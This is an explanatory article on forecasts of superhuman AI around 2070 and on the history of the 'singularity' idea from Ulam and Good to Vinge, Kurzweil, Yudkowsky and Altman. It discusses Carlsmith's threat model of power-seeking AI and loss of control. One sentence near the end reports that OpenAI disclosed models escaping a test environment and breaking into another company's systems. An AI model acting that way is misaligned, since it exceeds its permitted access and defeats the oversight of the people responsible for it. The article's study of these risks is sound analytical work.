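# Predictions of superhuman AI by 2070 and the idea of a technological singularity

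## What is being predicted, and where the year 2070 comes from

Predictions of superhuman AI are estimates of when machines will outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Academics, foundations, forecasting tournaments and AI companies have published many of them, mostly as probabilities for particular years. The same literature often discusses a technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so alien that human affairs cannot go on as before and nobody can predict what follows.

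Published predictions of superhuman AI are decades apart. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) pooled 1,714 researchers' answers from 2023 and estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. Several influential documents from 2021 to 2023 give probabilities for 2070. The dates differ partly because people wrote at different times and partly because they disagree about the evidence, but a good part of the spread arises because they are predicting different events.

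### The events that forecasters date

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work, so a machine that can reason but cannot lay bricks does not qualify. The 2023 survey kept this wording and told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist before anyone uses it. The 2017 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, the point when people could build machines to do any given job better and more cheaply than a human. Researchers date this much later than HLMI, even though the two sound almost identical.

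Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) borrowed Wikipedia's wording at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. That definition leaves out physical work and cost. Other writers include cost, as did the two prize contests below. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) remarked that people sometimes use AGI to mean just "the big AI thing".

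Transformative AI is a term for an effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced it for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three routes, any one of which is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
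- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages as of 2016;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

Some later forecasters instead used a growth threshold, a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Superintelligence is the most demanding of the common terms. Karnofsky used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

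A single system could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an AI might advance technology as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did by reading the whole scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments for human technicians to carry out. The same AI might be unable to nurse a patient, drive a lorry or argue a case in court.

| Event | Does this AI count? | Why |
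|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, as a historic transition | Yes | Only the size of the effect matters |
| Transformative AI, as 15% growth in a year | Unclear | The Industrial Revolution itself never came near that rate |
| HLMI | No | People still do many tasks better |
| AGI, as any intellectual task | No | It cannot argue the case |
| Superintelligence | No | It excels in one domain |

HLMI could also arrive without the historic transition, for example if engineers could build machines for every job but governments banned their use.

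The choice of event can change a forecast a great deal. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a survey, taken between November 2022 and February 2023, of 78 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Their median probability for AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that changes the world as profoundly, was 13%. For transformative AI by the same year, in the sense of 15% growth, it was 3.8%.

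### Reading a forecast that covers many years

A forecaster who does not know when something will happen can divide 100% of probability among the years in which it might, including a share for "never". This division is called a probability distribution over years. The probability that the event happens "by 2070" is the sum of the shares from now through 2070, called the cumulative probability. A forecaster who gives 40% by 2070 might put less than 1% on 2070 itself. The cumulative probability can never fall as the deadline moves later. The year in which it reaches 50% is the median year, and the year with the largest single share is the mode.

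In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its probabilities about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, supplied those probabilities in a much-discussed forecast. He put 20% on AGI by 1 January 2043 and 60% by 1 January 2100. By AGI he meant that for any human in any job, some computer program could do the same job for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree would also count, so the research system imagined above might well qualify.

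He gave no figure for 2070, but a straight line between his two points supplies one. The line climbs 40 percentage points in 57 years, and 2070 comes 27 years along it:

20% + 40% × (27 ÷ 57) ≈ 39%

The straight line assumes that every year between 2043 and 2100 adds the same probability, about 0.7 percentage points. Beckstead described a distribution that slopes downward, with roughly twice as much probability per year at the start of the century as at the end. Suppose the yearly probability falls steadily from late 2022 to half its initial size in 2100, and the total is 60%. The total by 2043 is then just under 20%, which matches his stated figure, and the total by 2070 is about 41%. The choice of line hardly matters here, but it would matter much more for a forecaster who expected either a breakthrough soon or none for a very long time.

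In the sloping version of this forecast, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in the early 2080s, but the most likely single year is the first. That result follows from the simple shape Beckstead chose and shouldn't be taken seriously as a prediction. The remaining 40% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. As possible obstacles, he mentioned stagnating hardware, too little data, people not being clever enough to solve the problem, and difficulties he had not thought of.

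Newspapers have confused the modal year for AGI with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* around what was then their modal year. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, the Guardian and other papers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with the new median-based results. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, compared the medians. Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035, a shift of roughly two and a half to three and a half years.

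Beckstead called his probabilities fair betting odds, meaning that he would have been about equally willing to take either side of the bet. He answered "No" to the question of whether they were backed by detailed published models and strong empirical regularities. He had combined a belief that computers will eventually do whatever brains do, a starting probability based on how long people have been trying to build AGI, an expectation that hardware and algorithms would keep improving for some decades, and a very wide range of guesses about how much computation AGI needs. A figure of 39% derived from such odds is no more precise than the odds themselves.

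### How 2070 became a yardstick

The trail of the year leads back to Joseph Carlsmith's report, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy in April 2021. Carlsmith examined an argument that AI systems would seek power over people and cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The argument has six premises and needs all of them. The opening premise is the one about timing. It holds that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

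- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion;
- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness: their models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

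Carlsmith put this premise at about 65%. That number is cited as a forecast of superhuman AI, but it is for something narrower. A system only has to outperform humans at one set of tasks that confer power, and he said he deliberately set the bar low enough to include weaker systems. Building such systems also only has to be feasible; nobody has to have built one. His test is stricter than most in another respect, because the research AI described earlier would fail it unless it also made its own plans and understood how power could help it carry them out.

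He spent little of the report on the 65% estimate. He pointed to several Open Philanthropy investigations, including Ajeya Cotra's model based on the computing power of the human brain, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. He drew on his colleagues' work for his estimate, so its closeness to Cotra's should not count as independent confirmation. He put the probability of the whole chain of events, ending in catastrophe, at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

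Carlsmith said he chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims proved right or wrong. He added that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period.

The Future Fund used the same year in a different question. It asked how likely it is, if someone develops AGI by 2070, that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of that AGI. Beckstead said 15%, and the fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved the figure to 7% or to 35%. He did not explain the choice of year, but it probably came from Carlsmith, whose analysis he found congenial, though he thought its final estimate might be a little low. The 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and does not include the chance that it will. Multiplying it by the 39% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about a 6% chance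 of both. This is not the probability of catastrophe by 2070, because the question sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe.

FTX went bankrupt within weeks, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest of its own. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 and on the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at about human cost or less. Schukraft and Favaloro called the concept "notoriously thorny" and also welcomed essays about transformative or human-level AI. Neither contest asked entrants how likely AGI was by 2070.

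The judges of the Open Philanthropy essay contest were all employees of the foundation. According to the contest rules (Open Philanthropy 2023), their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. In the comments, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the foundation held strong and unusual views about AI, and that outside judges would make the exercise more credible. The organisers acknowledged the concern about groupthink but kept the panel because the essays were meant to change the foundation's own views. Thorstad's objection also applies to the choice of 2070. Carlsmith, Cotra, Karnofsky and the contest judges all worked at the foundation, and Beckstead cited its reports heavily, so the repeated appearance of 2070 in their writings is weak evidence that anything in particular will happen by then.

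The superforecasters' 13% shows that the 2070 benchmark spread beyond that circle. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament they took part in, asked them about 2070 using a definition of AGI that matches the Future Fund's almost word for word. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the tournament, and Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI.

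So 2070 was a convenient reference year, not a date produced by any single model. The other years in these documents have similar origins. Open Philanthropy explained that 2036, the deadline in many of its forecasts, was simply 20 years after Karnofsky's 2016 prediction. The Future Fund also set its 2043 deadline 20 years ahead.

### Karnofsky's synthesis and the missing experts

In the best-known attempt to combine the evidence of that period, *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky estimated a chance of more than 10% of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives roughly 54% by 2070. He described the event more loosely than he had in 2016, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

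Karnofsky reached these figures by weighing several kinds of evidence, without using a formula to combine them. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20%, 50% and 70% for his three years. The brain-based model gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A calculation based only on the length of the search for such AI and the resources spent on it gave 8%, 13% and 20%. He treated this calculation more as a guide to how surprised anyone should be than as an estimate in its own right. Giving it equal weight would make the figure for 2100 much lower. He also noted that he had merged definitions for simplicity, since the survey asked about human-level machine intelligence.

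He acknowledged that no expert consensus supported his claims, though none that he knew of contradicted them, and outside specialists had reviewed most of the technical reports. He wrote that the topic had no "field" of experts devoted to it. It draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and no job or credential covers them all. He did not want to rely on AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions. He also agreed with sceptics that the people discussing the topic were few, alike and insular.

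Karnofsky gave three reasons not to wait, as a sceptic might, until hundreds of experts have criticised one another's work and reached agreement. First, time may be short. He likened the arrival of transformative AI to a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which every additional year of preparation is valuable. Second, publicity is the most likely way to find a mistake, because a claim that people take seriously attracts critics. His colleagues had written their reports and commissioned reviews partly to expose fatal objections. Third, a person who always waits for consensus will never act early on something important, and he thought avoiding that was worth some risk of self-delusion.

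The arguments about urgency and about waiting concern how to act under uncertainty. They would be about as strong if the chance by 2100 were one third, so they don't support the estimate of two thirds. The argument from criticism is relevant to the estimate, because a claim that survives determined attack deserves more trust, but how much more depends on whether the most capable critics took part. Karnofsky acknowledged that they might have found the idea too silly to engage with.

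His figures also date from 2021, when Lifland held roughly the same ones, partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. In July 2022, after AI had improved on mathematics and general-knowledge tests much faster than he expected, Lifland moved his median from about 2060 to about 2050. By January 2026, his median was 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

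## How the singularity came to be described as a turning point

Carlsmith, Karnofsky and the survey researchers attached definitions and years to the events they forecast. The technological singularity is an older idea. It first appeared in print in one sentence of a mathematician's obituary, without a definition or a year. Later writers proposed several different causes for it. They took the word from mathematics and physics, where it has more exact meanings.

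### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. For example, 1 ÷ x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and has no value when x is 0. A growth formula can behave the same way. Suppose an index of technology equals 100 ÷ (2050 − year). The index is 2 in 2000, 4 in 2025 and 100 in 2049, and has no value in 2050. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

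An index that doubles every 25 years also goes from 2 in 2000 to 4 in 2025, but it reaches only 8 by 2050. This growth is exponential, so it stays finite however long it lasts. Many people who predict a singularity describe growth that is only exponential.

The best-known singularity in physics is at the centre of a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a collapsing star can become infinitely dense there, and most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer works. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down". The event horizon lies some distance out from the centre, and not even light can escape from inside it. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon but may still have a good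 theory of what lies just beyond it, whereas general relativity cannot be used to describe the singularity itself.

### Von Neumann and accelerating technology

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary published by the American Mathematical Society in 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. They had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

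Ulam's obituary of von Neumann mentions the singularity in only one sentence, which gives no date and does not describe what would come afterwards. Ulam named technology in general as the cause and did not mention intelligent machines, though von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system. Just before that sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose interest in science. He did not put the singularity remark in quotation marks, so its wording is probably Ulam's, and either man could have thought of the comparison.

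Ulam and von Neumann both knew "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves more erratically than just growing to infinity. For example, e raised to the power 1 ÷ x grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, but shrinks towards zero as x approaches zero from below. On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. This method can't extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam may therefore have meant that anyone who works out the future from the past, as von Neumann did, will reach a point where the method fails. He may also just have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

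Ulam called most of his friend von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War amazingly correct, but said that von Neumann had also wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a much more specific cause. In a 1959 report, part of which Stafforini quotes in a collection, he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

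The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
3. It could design machines better than itself.
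4. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step follows from the definition. The third is plausible because a machine that is a better designer than the people who built it ought to be able to improve on their work, unless they had already come close to the best possible design. The fourth step requires each generation to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the process to run away, and Good gave no reason in the passage to expect this. James Barrat, in an extract from his book about AI published in Gizmodo, calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof", which overstates it. The main dispute about the argument is still whether the fourth step holds.

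Good did not use the word "singularity". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how engineers build AI today. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would devise.

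### Vinge and the failure of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, centred the idea of the singularity on people's inability to guess what would follow it. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his short article in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the article as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

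His evidence came from his own trade, science fiction, where he thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, to set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, gave the fuller account that most later writers cite. Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is close to what physicists mean by a singularity. He thought the cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain. He suspected that enhancing people with computers would be much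 easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge compared the singularity with the rise of humans to explain why it would be a sharp break. Other animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind able to run these trials much faster still would be as far from people as people are from other animals.

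He added that such minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This matters, because it can turn Good's explosion into a singularity in the mathematical sense. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and infinitely many generations fit inside it. If every generation takes two years, the improvements never pile up at a particular date. Vinge did not work through this arithmetic, and he called the process an "exponential runaway". In practice, physical limits would stop it well short of infinity.

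Vinge knew Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, but von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would just have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence correctly but had missed its most disturbing consequence, that a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

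Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Engineers might then be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. But Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

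Vinge claimed that the future beyond this point is unknowable, but he still made some predictions about it. He expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-level mind running faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is also better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would not reach human insights in a thousand years of thinking. His claim about the limits of prediction is more convincing for strongly superhuman minds, since people already have some idea of what a faster version of themselves might do.

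### Kurzweil's curve and Bostrom's return to Good

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected this around 2045, a date he based mainly on trends in computing power. He attributed the change to the exponential improvement of technology in general, as each generation of tools helps people build the next. His account is closer to Ulam's than to Good's, though he also expected machines to overtake people.

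He took from the mathematics the impression of a curve becoming vertical, which an exponential curve never does. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in every decade, so no decade stands out. To find a turning point on the curve, a forecaster has to add a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a human brain.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated the creation of a superintelligence as the turning point and an intelligence explosion as a possible cause. In a passage excerpted on Bookmate, he suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario. Bostrom mostly avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in so many senses and it had picked up techno-utopian associations. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

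### Yudkowsky's three claims

By 2007, people arguing about the singularity often meant different things by it. Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher who worked on the intelligence explosion, sorted their views into three schools and described a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

- **Accelerating change:** technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which allow people to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. He named Kurzweil as an advocate.
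- **Event horizon:** minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. He named Vinge.
- **Intelligence explosion:** minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to make further improvements. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. He named Good and himself.

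The threshold of one in the last claim works as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, a single improvement results in an average of ten, including itself, before the process stops. If each leads to more than one on average, the total has no such limit.

Yudkowsky thought that the three modest claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. Projecting today's rate of hardware progress to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that the rate will stay the same, although the designers would by then be machines that may think much faster than people.

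One of the claims can also be true while another is false. If a laboratory tries in 2045 to build a machine more intelligent than any person, which claim turns out to be true depends on whether it succeeds and what the machine can do.

| The laboratory's attempt | Claim that holds | Why the other two fail |
|---|---|---|
| It fails, and so does everyone else's. Human researchers with better tools keep inventing faster, on curves so regular that manufacturers plan decades ahead. | Accelerating change | Prediction still works, and no machine improves itself |
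| It succeeds after decades of progress at a constant pace. The machine cannot find a better design. Governments follow its advice on law and diplomacy, which nobody can anticipate. | Event horizon | Technology does not speed up, and there are no further generations |
| It succeeds after decades of slowing progress. Thousands of better generations follow within a month. They reliably do the one job their makers set, which is to prove theorems, and have little effect on anything else. | Intelligence explosion | Technology as a whole has not been accelerating, and most of life is as predictable as before |

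The theorem-proving future also shows a weakness in the strong event-horizon claim. Yudkowsky illustrated that claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that a person would have to play as well as it does to know where it will move. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that it will beat an ordinary player. Similarly, people who know a superhuman machine's aims may be able to predict the result without predicting the steps. How much of the future they can predict then depends on how well they know those aims.

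Yudkowsky said that Vinge coined the word "singularity" and that the event horizon was its original meaning. Vinge did coin the phrase "technological singularity", but Ulam had used "singularity" in print 25 years before that to describe accelerating technology. Vinge's 1993 essay also contains all three claims. It opens with the acceleration of progress, takes the idea of runaway growth in intelligence from Good, and concludes that existing models would fail. A reader who agreed with one of these claims could come away believing the other two as well.

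Yudkowsky also rejected some definitions as empty. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that nothing follows from this definition, and that a thesis needs separate premises and conclusions before people can test its predictions.

### Why a foundation chose "transformative AI"

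When Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, it needed a term for judging how much was at stake. Karnofsky started from a grant-maker's usual questions about how many people something affects and how deeply. He then asked which developments in history had been most significant, and whether AI could compare with them. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which became the benchmark for transformative AI.

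Karnofsky explained the new term by comparing it with superintelligence, AGI and HLMI rather than the singularity. He defined the event by its resemblance to past transitions, whereas Vinge defined the singularity by the failure of all existing models, which makes it unlike anything before. Karnofsky pointed out that two such transitions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

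The new term does not require any of Yudkowsky's three claims. AI could change the world as much as steam power and factories did even if progress stayed steady, people understood the machines and no machine designed another. Karnofsky also left open whether such AI would have anything like human consciousness. He kept the category broad partly because his forecast relied on there being many possible routes.

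Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it despite the comparison with history, perhaps because businesses and politicians were already talking about a "fourth industrial revolution", usually meaning something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change after the original Industrial Revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He explained that AI did not have to produce its full effect within the forecast period to qualify, as long as the effect was more or less locked in by then. Some policy writers have nevertheless used the term for changes on the scale of electricity, or for AI that already exists.

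### Altman brings the word back

The heads of AI companies brought the word "singularity" back into general use, above all Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story online: "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the "takeoff" had begun.

Altman's evidence was that researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research. He admitted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described two other loops. Profits from AI pay for more computers to run it, and robots might eventually build more robots, along with the factories and data centres that AI needs. He expected these loops to keep accelerating progress, but thought people in the 2030s would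 still love their families and swim in lakes. He predicted that the singularity would happen "bit by bit", as each wonder became routine.

Altman combined parts of the meaning of "singularity" that do not fit together well. The event horizon suits a change that people barely notice at the time, since according to general relativity a traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without feeling anything unusual, though the traveller could never turn back. Altman also compared progress to an exponential, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". He was right about exponentials, which means the curve has no turning point. His account mostly describes accelerating change, with some early signs of Good's explosion.

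Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media about Sam Altman's claim that AI had begun to improve itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, welcomed parts of Altman's essay but accused him of trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, by default it would not.

Altman has since given conflicting accounts of whether the singularity has begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He expected it to be "awesome for the world". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

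Journalists defined "singularity" differently. ABC7 defined it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, described it as the point where AI-driven change outpaces people's ability to follow it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote about AI advancing beyond human control and comprehension, and noted that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold. These definitions are so loose that Altman could have been correct in both July and December, or in neither. He also leads a company that profits from excitement about AI, so his use of the word is poor evidence of how close any event is.

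Elon Musk said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills".

In his December interview, Altman said he was not very confident that companies could start full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, without something going wrong for people. He therefore wanted AI laboratories to accept common limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, a conclusion he said he had reached with regret as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". A week earlier, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman had set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

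According to Sanders, Altman wanted such a limit so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". The cap is thus meant to keep people from reaching Vinge's horizon. Altman did not think it had to be permanent, since he expected people to become smarter too, much as Vinge had hoped they might with the help of computers. Vinge's argument about competition is an objection to the cap, because a laboratory that slows down alone may only hand the lead to another. This is presumably why Altman asked for common limits, but they would meet the objection only if every serious competitor, including those in other countries, kept to them. Limits also make sense only if people can still choose how fast to go, which is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon in 2025.

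### The comparison with religion

Critics have long compared belief in the singularity with belief in the end of the world. In both, a great change is coming soon, a being far greater than humans appears, and the result is paradise or destruction. The science writer John Horgan introduced the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by marvelling at intelligent people who believe things he finds preposterous. His examples were a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky. In 2007, Yudkowsky had complained about people who learn none of the three claims and conclude that the singularity is a "geek religion".

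Critics can find religious language in the original texts. Good expected humanity would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". Vinge imagined a universe full of benevolent gods, discussed immortality, and closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has grown past human comprehension.

The resemblance to predictions of the world's end is a reason to be careful with testimony. Many groups have expected the world to end within their own lifetimes, and all whose dates have passed were wrong. If a story of this kind attracts followers whether or not it is true, the number and sincerity of its followers are little evidence that it is true. This weakens any forecast that depends mainly on the personal judgement of people drawn to the subject. Karnofsky has a milder version of the same concern, worrying about a small and insular group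 of forecasters.

However, a story's shape does not determine whether it is true. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a sudden catastrophe caused by human cleverness, and physicists could establish that the bombs would work without asking why the story appealed to anyone. People can likewise examine the premises of Good's argument, such as the claim that a better designer can keep finding better designs.

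The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the charge of prophecy more directly. It said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that it did not regard the outcome as settled, because trying to influence a settled outcome would be pointless. This defends the institute's own position well but is less help to Vinge, who gave a range of dates and thought the event was unavoidable if it was possible, though he also named conditions under which it would never happen.

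Good did not believe in God, but according to Barrat's account in Gizmodo, he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because someone who starts at zero cannot learn from any evidence, even God's appearance. A sceptic could treat the singularity the same way. Its resemblance to failed prophecies might justify a low starting probability, which the sceptic could then raise or lower based on evidence about how well AI systems design their successors.

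## Dates worked out from the computing power of the brain

Vinge thought that superhuman AI might never emerge if brains do far more computing than most researchers supposed. Other forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing a brain does and to turn the answer into a date. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs, with the brain as a guide.
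2. Project how fast computation will get cheaper and how much somebody will pay for it.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The older version of this method compares the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain. The newer version estimates the total computation needed to train an AI, because modern systems learn from data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

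### Matching the brain's speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand unusually well what it does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that each of its million output fibres reports edges and movements in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such report, so a computer doing the retina's job would need

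1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's figure gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would have this much computing power in the 2020s.

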